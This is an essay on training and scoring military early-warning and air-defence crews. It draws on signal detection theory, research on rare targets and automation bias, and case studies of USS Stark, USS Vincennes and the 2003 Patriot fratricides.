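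Signal detection theory can be used to calculate how much a crew's best threshold changes when launches become rarer. Suppose the crew's evidence for real and false events forms two bell curves with peaks 2.2 standard deviations apart. If half the events in a drill are launches, the crew makes the fewest mistakes with a threshold halfway between the peaks. If 1 event in 100 is a launch, the best threshold is higher by ln(99)/2.2, or about 2.1 standard deviations. The table shows the expected results of each threshold for 1,000 alerts that include 10 launches.

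| Threshold | Launches reported, out of 10 | False reports, out of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned in a drill where half the events are launches | 8.6 | 134 |
| Gives the fewest mistakes when 1 in 100 is a launch | 1.6 | 0.7 |

If a crew on duty used the reporting threshold it had learned in drills, it would send its commanders many false reports. But it would miss most launches if it adapted perfectly to the real base rate, because it would be treating a miss and a false report as equally bad. Once commanders have set a threshold that reflects how bad each mistake is, they should check whether the drills are moving crews towards or away from it.

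People can find it hard to discard a base rate they have learned through practice. Tai, Grange and Honey (2026), in *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, had 48 students play firefighters who had to remove explosive cylinders from among 25 of similar size in a smoke-filled virtual building. Half trained with about two explosive cylinders per building and half with about six. Before the test, the researchers accurately told everyone whether to expect more, fewer or about the same number.

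Students who had trained with six hazards and were tested with two removed more harmless cylinders than students who had trained with two, even though they knew there were now fewer hazards. An alarm and the threat of an explosion did not change this pattern. Each combination of training and test had only 12 students, and they had good reason to be cautious because there was little penalty for removing a harmless cylinder. Even so, telling crews that attacks are rarer in real life than in the simulator probably won't undo the effect of simulator training. Tai and colleagues suggest changing the number of hazards regularly during training.

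The same effect can be useful when a crew reports too little. In 2007 Jeremy Wolfe's group tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, including making them work in pairs and forcing them to slow down. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one raised detection. That method interrupted long stretches of rare targets and no feedback with short bursts of frequent targets and feedback. The bursts also raised false alarms, as would be expected if they mainly lowered people's thresholds for reporting a target.

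In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) repeated the burst with 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. One search in ten contained a T. Adding 50 searches with feedback, half of which contained a T, improved detection in the ordinary searches. Scattering 50 extra targets through the session worked about as well. In a later experiment with a harder display, detection rose from 68% to 76%.

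False alarms hardly changed, so Becker and colleagues concluded that the students had become better at finding targets, not just more willing to report them. But the students gave false alarms in only about 1% to 2% of searches, so few that a change in their threshold for reporting a target would be hard to detect. The eye-tracking evidence is more persuasive. Students looked sooner at letters that resembled the extra targets, and they less often missed a target by failing to look at it.

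However, when students searched for both Ts and Os but all the extra targets were Ts, they improved only at finding Ts. If every simulated attack starts with missiles launched from submarines off the coast, a crew may likewise become quicker at spotting only that kind of attack.

A sensible programme would use two kinds of session. Practice sessions would contain many real events of many types, because crews need to see them often to learn to recognise them. Test sessions would contain few, sometimes none, and the number would vary unpredictably. Some test sessions should also be long and dull, so that the instructor can measure the crew's attention during a quiet watch.

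### Whether to announce a drill

People who know they are in a drill expect something to happen, so a crew in a two-hour simulator exercise will watch the screens more closely than it would on its fourth night shift. An announced drill can show whether a crew knows the procedure, but it is a poor guide to how well the crew watches when it expects nothing.

Airports test baggage screeners during their normal work. Software adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, and the screener learns afterwards that the threat was fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of the fakes. At many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum must take remedial training and pass a test before they return to work.

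The method depends on the fakes looking real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images, and 34% of those images had a visible flaw or an unlikely scenario. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, and in others it was somewhere no terrorist would hide it. These problems affected 65% of fakes placed among loose items in a tray but only 8% of those placed in a bag. A screener who learns to spot bad fakes will get a high score without being any better at finding real bombs.

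Crews may recognize that a missile launch is simulated because its heat signal rises too smoothly or because the radar site's telephone report is suspiciously complete. RAND's scripts for telephone calls were an early attempt to deal with this problem.

Seeded tests may also improve detection less than a second reviewer does. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cancers among the images did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Warning crews already have an evaluator and a crew chief who can review the operator's decision. If those reviewers look at the data for themselves, seeded launches may be more useful for measuring the crew than for improving it.

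A fake attack on a live missile-warning console may reach other command posts, as test data did in November 1979, whereas a fake gun in an airport drill affects only one bag. RAND's field equipment put imaginary aircraft on real scopes and let staff switch quickly back to live data, so a station could have made the same kind of mistake on a smaller scale.

Unannounced fake attacks would also teach crews to assume that any attack on their screens is a drill. If a crew saw one fake attack a month and real attacks came once in 10,000 years, the illustrative rate used earlier, the crew would be right to assume this, because there would be 120,000 fake attacks for every real one. Fake attacks therefore belong in a separate simulator. Instructors could more safely add simulated ordinary launches to live consoles, because crews see real ones every day, but only if the equipment physically prevents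 the resulting reports from leaving the room.

Instructors can preserve some surprise in simulator sessions by telling crews the month but not the day, the length or whether anything will happen. Commanders who might otherwise react to a drill need to know the exact time.

### Faults in the computer as well as the sensors

Drills that contain only launches and harmless events teach a crew to judge what the sensors detect, but give the crew no practice with a computer that produces wrong information, as one did in June 1980. Experiments on a simulated spacecraft show that such practice can help, but that its effect is narrow.

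In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained engineering students to supervise a spacecraft's life-support system. An automatic aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to check it. For half the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training. In the test that followed, it missed the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the fourteenth. The results cover 23 students.

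| What happened in the test | Students who had only received a warning | Students who had practised with missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Did not notice the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Did not notice the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

The warning alone had little effect, but two missed faults in training made a large difference. The group without that practice caught up as soon as the aid had failed once. Practising with missed faults did not protect against a wrong diagnosis.

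In a related experiment published the same year, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had some participants practise with wrong diagnoses instead, and those participants later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that five of all 24 participants in that experiment (21%) followed a wrong diagnosis. The gap between 21% and about 75% can't safely be attributed to training, because the experiments were separate and the 21% includes people who had not had the practice. The practice again had a narrow effect, as it did not make people watch the system more closely when the aid was silent.

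In 2016 Jürgen Sauer, Alain Chavaillaz and David Wastell tested whether the effects would last. They gave 45 people three and a half hours of training with an aid that was fully reliable, missed faults, or misdiagnosed them. A week later the participants took a three-hour test that contained both kinds of failure. Those whose training aid had missed faults were very likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. Across the experiment, wrong diagnoses led to many more errors than missed faults did. The differences in trust that the training had produced disappeared during the test.

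These findings partly contradict Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The experiments support that conclusion if "prevent" means eliminate, but practice with a particular failure clearly reduced the matching errors, at least among small groups of students over a few hours or days.

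A designer therefore has to seed each type of failure separately. Four would cover most of what the earlier false alarms involved.

| Seeded fault | Where the crew can find the truth | Habit that the drill tests |
|---|---|---|
| The computer misses a real launch | Raw satellite data, or a call from a radar site | Trusting silence |
| The display shows missiles that no sensor has detected | Direct feeds from the sensors | Trusting the display |
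| The computer detects a real launch but gives the wrong impact area | The radar track | Accepting a diagnosis |
| A radar mistakes a harmless object for a missile | A different type of sensor, or intelligence | Trusting raw data |

These faults should be rare in practice sessions, because a crew that sees the computer fail in every drill will learn to ignore it. The students who had practised with missed faults saw the aid fail twice in ten. A real warning computer may fail a few times a year, so crews who assumed the same rate for their own equipment would badly overestimate how often it fails. The results support short sessions spread over the year, since one recent failure helped as much as a block of earlier training, and trust gradually returns once the computer works properly again.

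### A real attack after a false alarm

Hart and Goldwater asked in 1980 whether crews could recognise a real attack that came soon after stray data. Instructors can test this fairly cheaply in a simulator. The instructor first runs a simulated attack with no false alarm before it, and records how long the crew takes to report it and which checks it makes. Weeks later, the crew deals with a false display and closes the conference, and then a comparable attack begins. The difference between the two reporting times is the delay the false alarm caused.

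The gap between the fault and the simulated attack should vary. Half the crew may still be on the telephone about the fault after two minutes, but by 40 minutes everyone may have relaxed and the technicians may have switched off a data line. If NORAD did cut its output to the other posts for six minutes on 3 June 1980, a designer would want to include a similar interruption. The exercise should then check whether anyone has taken over watching the direct feeds.

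Most false alarms in the simulator should still be followed by nothing. If an attack always follows, crews will learn that a computer fault is a sign of war, which is the mistake Podvig warned about. Some sessions could instead follow the false alarm with a harmless launch, so the crew has to look at real missile data and decide that the launch threatens nobody.

It is hard to predict how a false display would affect crews. In the spacecraft experiment, students who had just been caught out by a missed fault were much better at noticing the next one, and a false display could likewise make a crew more alert. But the students learned to distrust silence, whereas a false display teaches a crew to distrust what it sees, so it may well slow the response to a real attack shown on the same screen. The spacecraft results suggest that both effects could occur in the same crew.

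### What to tell the crew, and when

RAND's researchers believed that crews improved because they learned their results quickly, and Mackworth's clock experiment also supported prompt feedback. Later research on rare targets found that immediate feedback has a drawback.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other objects hardly changed. The reluctance was greater in studies that gave feedback after every search, probably because nearly all feedback confirms that people were right to report nothing when targets are rare.

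These effects may be overstated, because smaller studies found larger ones, which often means that journals have published striking results and not dull ones. Caruso and colleagues found no clear effect from summaries given at the end of a block of searches, but those data came from a single publication. The findings may also not apply to warning crews, because baggage and letter searches last seconds, whereas a warning crew discusses an event and can ask for more data.

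In practice sessions with many launches, instructors should give feedback immediately, while the crew still remembers what it saw. In sessions with few launches, they should wait until the end and review all the events together. Otherwise, a crew might hear "correct, no launch" 40 times in a row and absorb little else.

What the instructor talks about matters as much as the timing. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammogram experiment in which participants started reporting too many cancers after researchers exaggerated how many they had missed. A commander who discusses only missed launches could likewise lead a crew to report too many, and one who discusses only false reports could lead it to report too few.

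Feedback is better when the instructor explains the evidence. After a false alarm, the instructor can show its track beside that of a real launch and point to where they diverge. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training* supports spending time on harmless events. In four experiments, researchers taught novices to recognise 14 kinds of safe item in luggage instead of teaching them what weapons looked like. The novices could then search simulated bags effectively because they knew what to rule out. Warning crews have plenty of similar material, since every false alarm from a ship, a refinery or a falling rocket body can go into a training library.

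### Scoring a drill

Suppose two crews each run a drill with 10 real launches and 40 false events. Crew A reports all 10 launches and 12 of the false events. Crew B reports 7 launches and 1 false event. Crew B was right 46 times out of 50 and crew A only 38 times. The number of correct answers is a bad score here, though, because a crew that reported nothing would have got 40.

Signal detection theory replaces it with two scores. The first, d' (pronounced "d-prime"), is the separation described earlier and measures how well a crew tells real events from false ones. The second, c, measures bias. It is negative when the crew reports readily and positive when the crew is reluctant to report.

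**d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)**

**c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]**

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% gives 0, about 84% gives 1, and about 16% gives −1. Rates of 0% or 100% give infinite values, so the formula can't produce a usable score for crew A, which has a perfect hit rate. A common solution is to add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total.

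For crew A, the adjusted hit rate is 10.5 out of 11, or 95.5%, and the adjusted false-alarm rate is 12.5 out of 41, or 30.5%. The z values are 1.69 and −0.51. Subtracting the second from the first gives a d' of 2.20, and half their sum with the sign reversed gives a c of −0.59.

Crew B's hit rate is 7.5 out of 11, or 68.2%, and its false-report rate is 1.5 out of 41, or 3.7%. The z values are 0.47 and −1.79, so d' is 2.26 and c is +0.66. The table adds an invented crew C, which has as many misses as crew B and as many false reports as crew A.

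| Crew | Launches reported, out of 10 | False events reported, out of 40 | Correct answers | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 | 76% | 2.2 | −0.6 |
| B | 7 | 1 | 92% | 2.3 | +0.7 |
| C | 7 | 12 | 70% | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Crews A and B are equally good at telling launches from other events, but crew A reports too readily and crew B too reluctantly. Crew A needs practice at ruling out harmless events and a clear explanation of the harm a false report can do. Crew B needs instructions to report on weaker evidence and practice sessions in which launches are common. Giving both crews the same lecture about vigilance would make crew A worse. Crew C has no bias to correct and needs to learn what launches look like.

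Which crew has the better threshold depends on the job. Crew A would suit the "assured" warning that overseas commanders want. Crew B's reluctance would be easier to defend in a centre that warns of an attack on North America, though the crew would still have missed three launches in ten.

These scores are rough because, with so few events, the margin of error on each d' is more than 1 in either direction. A difference of 0.1 is therefore too small to rank crews on. The difference in c between crews A and B is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. The scores also depend on the correction used. Caruso and colleagues used another common rule, which changes only rates of 0% and 100%, and under that rule the two crews would have scored 2.2 and 2.5. With the correction used here, a crew that reported nothing would get a d' of about 0.6 without showing any skill, so low scores from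 short drills are very weak evidence of skill.

Crew A's perfect record on 10 launches is also weak evidence of a low miss rate. If a crew's true miss rate is *p*, its chance of catching 10 launches in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 26%. A crew that misses a quarter of all launches could therefore have a perfect drill by luck, and the instructor can be 95% confident only that the true miss rate is below about 26%. To lower that limit to 5%, the crew would have to catch 59 launches without a miss, and to lower it to 1%, 299. Instructors should combine results from many drills of similar difficulty.

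Counting a crew's checks gives useful information sooner, because the crew makes checks on every event. Bahner and colleagues recorded which readings each student opened before accepting the aid's diagnosis, and compared them with the readings needed to confirm it. Over nine faults that the aid diagnosed correctly, students who later caught its wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the necessary readings, while those who later followed it had opened 49%. An instructor could have identified many of the students at risk before the aid made any wrong diagnosis.

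The measure is imperfect because a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened everything they needed. Instructors should therefore ask crews both whether they made a check and what it showed. In a warning drill, the record could include how long it took someone to look at the direct sensor feeds, whether anyone telephoned the radar site, and what confidence level the crew reported. Over many drills, the instructor can see how often events that the crew reported with high confidence were real.

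### What perfect scores hide

Crews respond to what their commanders reward, as a cheating scandal in the US nuclear force showed. In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had shared answers to their monthly proficiency tests. By the end of the month it had suspended 92 officers, almost half of those who staffed the base's launch centres. In March it removed nine commanders, and the head of the missile wing resigned.

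Few of these officers needed to cheat to pass. The pass mark was 90%, but commanders had been using perfect scores to decide whom to promote, so a single wrong answer could damage a career. Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James said the officers had felt driven to score 100%. Warning crews watch for missiles rather than launch them, but they take tests within the same military culture.

Demanding perfect scores also kept Air Force instructors from seeing which procedures officers misunderstood. A base full of officers with unbroken perfect records should have looked suspicious. An officer with a 98% chance of getting each question right would get a perfect score on a 30-question test about 55% of the time, and would get perfect scores on all 12 monthly tests in a year less than once in a thousand years.

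A perfect score is even less realistic in a drill where real and false events look alike. A crew with a d' of 2.2 and no bias will misjudge about 14% of the real events and 14% of the false ones. Its chance of getting all 50 events right in the example above is less than one in a thousand. If a commander insists on a perfect score, somebody will probably leak the scenario or write an easier one.

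Demanding perfection on only one kind of error is easier to satisfy than demanding it on both, and may do more harm. Crews can avoid missing a launch by reporting everything, or avoid false reports by reporting almost nothing. The airport scheme judges screeners by the share of fake threats they detect, so they could score well by flagging every bag. The "mission failure" rule for overseas warning also tends to favor over-reporting.

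Rewards can correct a bias if commanders choose them carefully. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people missed fewer rare targets when finding them earned a larger reward. Such a reward could help crew B, but offering it to crew A without also counting false reports would be a mistake.

Commanders can also give credit for recovering from mistakes. In *Bridging the Gap*, Goldberg and Waltz argue that satellite operations need crew resource management, the teamwork training that airlines introduced after serious accidents. Part of that training assumes that people will make errors and teaches crews to catch them. It classifies errors as inconsequential, contained by the crew, or damaging. Goldberg and Waltz offer case studies rather than a trial with warning crews, but the classification suits drills well. A crew that releases a false report and cancels it within 20 seconds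 has shown a skill it will need on a real shift, but it gets no credit for this if the score counts only the false report.

After the scandal, the Air Force changed the monthly tests to pass or fail, which removed the reward for earning the last few points. A pass mark alone doesn't show whether a crew reports too much or too little, so instructors need the full counts of hits, false reports and checks. They should use those counts to plan the crew's next drill but keep them out of promotion files.

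## When training produced the wrong response

A commander who corrects a crew for underreacting can easily lead it to overreact. The best-documented cases come from warships and air-defence batteries, whose crews have minutes to decide whether an approaching aircraft is an attacker. These crews fire weapons as well as giving warnings, so their mistakes have led to public inquiries, several of which examined training.

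### USS Stark, May 1987

The frigate USS Stark was patrolling the Persian Gulf during the Iran–Iraq war when an Iraqi Mirage fighter hit it with two Exocet anti-ship missiles. The attack killed 37 sailors, and the crew never fired a weapon.

The crew of the USS Stark had known about the Mirage for more than an hour before the first missile hit. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, an American radar aircraft reported the fighter at about 8 p.m., and the ship's own radar picked it up at 8:58, 70 miles away. At 9:03 a radar operator asked to send the standard radio warning. The tactical action officer, who ran the ship's defences during that watch, answered, "No, wait." At 9:05 the Mirage turned towards the ship, but nobody noticed in the combat information centre, where the crew tracks aircraft and controls weapons. The officer saw the turn at 9:07, the same minute the Mirage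 launched its first missile, which hit at 9:09.

The Navy's inquiry under Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, which the U.S. Navy (2018) later released, found that the crew on watch had assumed the fighter would pass harmlessly. They were preparing to collect data for the routine report required afterwards. Nobody was at the weapons control officer's console, and the technician who operated a fire-control radar and the ship's last-resort defensive gun had left on personal business.

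They had learned from experience to expect a harmless flight. Iraq had flown 330 such missions in nine months and hit 40 ships, none of them American warships. By the rule of thumb used earlier for NORAD's conferences, 330 flights without an attack on a US warship are still consistent with a risk as high as 0.9% per flight, or about one attack every three months. Many of those flights never came near an American ship, so the record was even weaker evidence that a flight near one would be harmless.

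In a clear case of the cry-wolf effect, the main operator of the equipment that detects missile radars had switched off its audible alarm because, he said, it went off too easily and distracted him. But neither operator saw a missile warning on the screen, so it is unclear whether the sound would have helped.

Sharp concluded that the rules of engagement, the orders governing when a ship may fire, allowed Stark to defend itself before being hit. He blamed the captain for failing to provide "combat-oriented leadership". The U.S. Naval Institute article puts more weight on attitudes throughout the force, where commanders worried about mines and embarrassing incidents such as shooting down a friendly Iraqi aircraft.

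The actions of another ship's crew support Sharp. Three days earlier, an Iraqi Mirage had come within 39 miles of the destroyer USS Coontz. The crew asked the pilot to identify himself, turned the ship so that its weapons could be aimed at the plane, put a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys. The Mirage never turned towards Coontz. Like SAC starting its bombers' engines, the crew's precautions harmed no one and could all have been reversed.

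Stark's crew did much better once the missiles had hit. They put out the fires and saved the ship, although the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Was Ready* (1988) notes that none of their damage-control drills had been nearly as severe as the real fire. Evidently, a drill can be useful even if it is much milder than the real event, as long as the crew practises the right actions.

A training officer could have spotted the problem on any quiet evening by checking the combat information centre for silenced alarms and empty seats. A drill in which a simulated Mirage flew the usual route and then turned towards the ship would have tested whether anyone was still watching for that turn.

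### USS Vincennes, July 1988

Within days of the attack on Stark, the US commander in the Gulf said that the rules of engagement were unchanged, but the word for American warships was now "defend yourselves", according to Press' *U.S. Navy begins inquiry into Stark incident* (1987). Admiral William Crowe, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, explained that a later revision of the rules made clear that captains did not have to be shot at before responding and had an unambiguous duty to protect their ships. His comments appear in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), an inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty.

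On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that both airliners and Iranian fighters used. It flew towards the ship and did not answer repeated radio warnings. The captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat. One of his guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots had sent books and equipment sliding off the consoles. The two missiles he fired destroyed the aircraft, an Iranian airliner, and killed all 290 people aboard.

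Vincennes carried Aegis, the Navy's most advanced combination of radar, computers and missiles. Investigators could compare what the crew reported with what Aegis had recorded on tape.

| | What the crew reported | What the ship's system recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Identity signal | A military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters | Only a code of the type that civilian aircraft use |
| Altitude | Falling, to about 7,800 feet | Rising steadily, to 13,500 feet |
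| Speed | About 445 knots | About 385 knots |
| Route | Straying from the air corridor | Inside the corridor, about 3 miles from its centre |

The F-14 identification probably began with a slip. An operator selected the airliner as it took off, but his equipment kept monitoring the area around the airfield for almost 90 seconds after the airliner had left, and could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The operator announced a possible F-14, and the label appeared on the ship's large display.

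The false altitude is harder to explain. The sailor who coordinated the tactical information kept reporting that the aircraft was descending, though his console should have shown it climbing. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested that once he was sure an F-14 was attacking, he unconsciously distorted new data to fit that belief, an effect called "scenario fulfillment".

This was an informed guess. The two specialists arrived after the hearings had closed, and Fogarty wrote only that the distortion "may have played a major role". He also offered a simpler explanation, that the sailor had confused range with altitude or had read out ranges that others took for altitudes. A falling range would then have sounded like a descent. Three others on the watch supported the report of a descent, but Crowe doubted that they had concluded this independently. Several people later remembered an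 altitude of 7,800 feet, which was the airliner's true altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit it. They had probably confused the aircraft's fall with its approach.

Rogers's air-defence adviser passed on the report of a descent without checking the console directly in front of him. He told investigators he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable. Another officer had stood up and said the aircraft might be an airliner. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge this, but nobody followed up.

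The crew's training gave them some reason to expect an attack. Exercises before the deployment had included suicide aircraft, small-boat attacks and missiles fired from the shore. Vincennes sailed early and missed two exercises that ships normally completed before going to the Gulf, but its crew had practised picking out attackers among ordinary air traffic near an air base in the Philippines. Fogarty judged their training adequate.

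Their recent experience was also misleading. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. A crew could easily have learned that an aircraft worth challenging was almost never civilian. But those figures cover only the aircraft the ships chose to challenge. More than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf each week, and ten were due to leave Bandar Abbas on the day of the shootdown.

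### How much Stark explains Vincennes

There is some direct evidence that the Navy's correction of Stark's mistake led to Vincennes's. Fogarty listed the Stark attack among the influences on Rogers, and the new rules called for captains to act sooner. Career consequences also favored shooting. Stark's captain and weapons officer received reprimands and left the Navy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*, while the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that nobody faced discipline over Vincennes. A captain who compared the two cases would have concluded that shooting was safer for his career. That comparison was possible only after the airliner was down, so it matters more for later crews than for Rogers, who knew only what had happened to Stark's officers.

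Other evidence weakens the link. Sharp had found that the old rules already allowed self-defence, so the revision may have changed the rules' emphasis more than what they permitted. Rogers was in a gunfight, had warnings of an attack over the holiday weekend, and knew that Iranian fighters had taken off during a battle in April. He also held his fire at 20 miles, the range at which he had said he would shoot, because the aircraft was emitting no radar signals. The revision cannot explain why a sailor reported that the aircraft was descending while his console showed it climbing.

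The frigate USS Sides was about 18 miles away and tracked the same aircraft. Its captain judged the aircraft harmless because of its path, its lack of radar signals, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, and what Iranian aircraft had done before. His decision was easier because the aircraft was not heading for his ship and he was not fighting gunboats. But his judgment shows that the new rules alone were not enough to make a crew see the aircraft as an attacker.

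The senior officers disagreed about whether the false reports changed the outcome. General George Crist, who headed US forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. If so, the crew needed better evidence more than a higher threshold for firing. Crowe thought Rogers would probably have fired even if nobody had mentioned an F-14, because an unidentified aircraft that kept approaching and did not answer had to be treated as hostile. If he was right, the Navy had set its threshold so low that a crew could track an airliner correctly and still shoot it down because its pilots weren't listening on the emergency frequency.

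The most defensible conclusion is that the Stark incident reduced the amount of evidence needed to justify firing, and errors aboard Vincennes supplied that evidence. With only two ships to compare, nobody can say how much each factor contributed.

A training officer had several warning signs before Vincennes reached the Gulf. The officer in the ship's own air-defence post had not finished qualifying for it. The sailor who reported the descent thought the officer inexperienced and weak, which encouraged the sailor to take the lead. Rogers had moved the main air-defence job to an adviser who also had to talk on the radio. Yet the ship held the highest readiness ratings in every area that mattered. Those ratings evidently did not measure whether anyone would check an alarming report from a trusted colleague. An instructor could have tested this by having one team member report a false descent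 in a drill and watching whether anyone looked at the console.

Fogarty recommended that fleets practise among airliners. For example, some target drones could fly close to simulated attackers while following airliner routes and using airliner codes. Crowe wanted a senior officer to confirm any important report that arrived just as the captain was about to fire.

### Teaching officers to doubt their own story

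The Navy also funded Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a long research programme that began in 1990. Three of its researchers, Marvin Cohen, Jared Freeman and Bryan Thompson, addressed the problem of "scenario fulfillment". They had interviewed experienced naval officers and concluded that such officers usually recognise a situation quickly, build a story around it, and then look for faults in the story if there is time.

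Their training taught this in four steps, abbreviated as STEP.

1. **Story.** Assume that the first assessment is right, and say what must have happened before and what should happen next. If the aircraft is attacking, why did it leave from that airfield, and what should it do as it gets closer?
2. **Test.** Compare the story with the evidence, and try to explain anything that does not fit.
3. **Evaluate.** Count how many doubtful assumptions the explanations needed. If there are too many, build a different story.
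4. **Plan.** Prepare for the possibility that the preferred story is wrong.

Instructors helped officers with the second and third steps by having them imagine a crystal ball that showed their assessment was wrong. Officers had to explain how it was wrong, and each time they found an explanation, they had to assume it was incorrect and find another. They also learned to use the exercise only when they had time, a mistake would be serious, and the situation was unfamiliar or doubtful.

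The researchers tested versions of the training on 60 officers at the Navy's surface warfare school in Newport, Rhode Island, and 35 at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California. The officers worked through simulated air-defence scenarios and answered written questions about the intent of a suspicious track, the evidence that conflicted with their assessment, and other possible explanations. After training that lasted from about 90 minutes to a few hours, officers noticed more conflicting evidence and thought of more alternative explanations. Their assessments also showed some sign of moving closer to an expert's.

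These results are encouraging but limited. The questions tested exactly what the training had taught, so officers may have learned to write fuller answers without deciding any better. The officers were not tired, frightened or fighting gunboats. The experiments also provide little evidence about how long the habit lasts, or whether it would make an officer slower to fire at a real attacker, which was Stark's problem.

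Later work by Anne Helsdingen and colleagues partly answers the first objection. In two field studies published in 2010, they taught half the trainees critical thinking while the other half did the same exercises without that instruction. The instructed group made better decisions in the test scenarios, and in the more realistic study the benefit carried over to problems they had not practised.

Questioning a story can also strengthen a false one. An officer who is good at explaining away awkward facts could have decided that an attacking F-14 was using a civilian code as a disguise. Iranian military aircraft had been seen using such codes. The third step is meant to catch this by making the officer count these explanations. On Vincennes, checking a console would have been quicker than any of these steps. Crews who have only a minute or two probably need a short list of facts that somebody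 must always check, and should save the crystal ball for slower events and for practice.

### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Crew members on the USS Vincennes reported the wrong altitude even though the ship's computers had the right one. Fifteen years later, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system misidentified its targets, and its crews accepted its identifications.

Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it recommends a target and an operator must approve the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, the engineering psychologist Hawley (2017) writes that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. Patriot had to work lower down, among friendly aircraft. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but adopted it against Iraqi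 Scud missiles in 1991 and afterward had great confidence in it.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery classified a returning British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence and killed both airmen. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training focused on recognising generic threats and covered too little about threats specific to Iraq or how to spot false alarms. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

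Commanders responded by keeping the launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before anything fired. On 2 April, radar interference created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing several batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The Patriot's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the missile hit it, killing the pilot.

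The safeguard failed because nobody made sure that everyone knew what the added step did. The order "ready" had come to mean "fire", and the officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. An afternoon's drill on the new procedure, with a false track in it, might have exposed the problem.

The next correction for shooting too readily went much further. Within a few weeks, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, had taken away the batteries' authority to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that there is often too little time to get approval before a ballistic missile lands, and says the decision took Patriot "out of the fight". Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so nobody learned whether the restriction would have kept crews from firing in time.

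### What Hawley recommended and what the Army adopted

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, Texas, was worried about the crews' "absolute trust in automation" and asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate. The resulting project, Patriot Vigilance, reported to him in October 2004.

Hawley blamed the Army's training more than the crews. An Army board of inquiry had criticised training that relied on "rote drills" instead of high-level judgement. Crews practised a fixed sequence until they could do it quickly, and passing the drill became the measure of readiness. The board also recommended a reprimand for the officer who had given the order on 2 April. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

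Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, set out the project's two main recommendations: the Army should redefine operators' jobs so that they really oversaw the system, and it should require more expertise of them. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, separately called for scenarios that were confusing and included "unbriefed surprises".

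Adding the two Iraqi accidents to the simulator would not be enough. Hawley and Mares (2007) argue in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* that those accidents were examples of a wider class, and that the next one would look different. Their argument fits the experiments with seeded faults described earlier, in which practice with one kind of computer failure gave little protection against another. Hawley and Mares wanted operators to avoid both blind faith in the system and wholesale mistrust of it.

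The retraining went badly at first. In 2005 and 2006, Hawley and Mares watched a unit prepare to test new Patriot software. It completed its training events but did not meet its performance goals. By 2017 the Army had accepted that the system could be wrong, added scenarios like those of 2003, and taught crews how to question a classification. But it had not lengthened training substantially, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. According to Hawley, similar mistakes still happened in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

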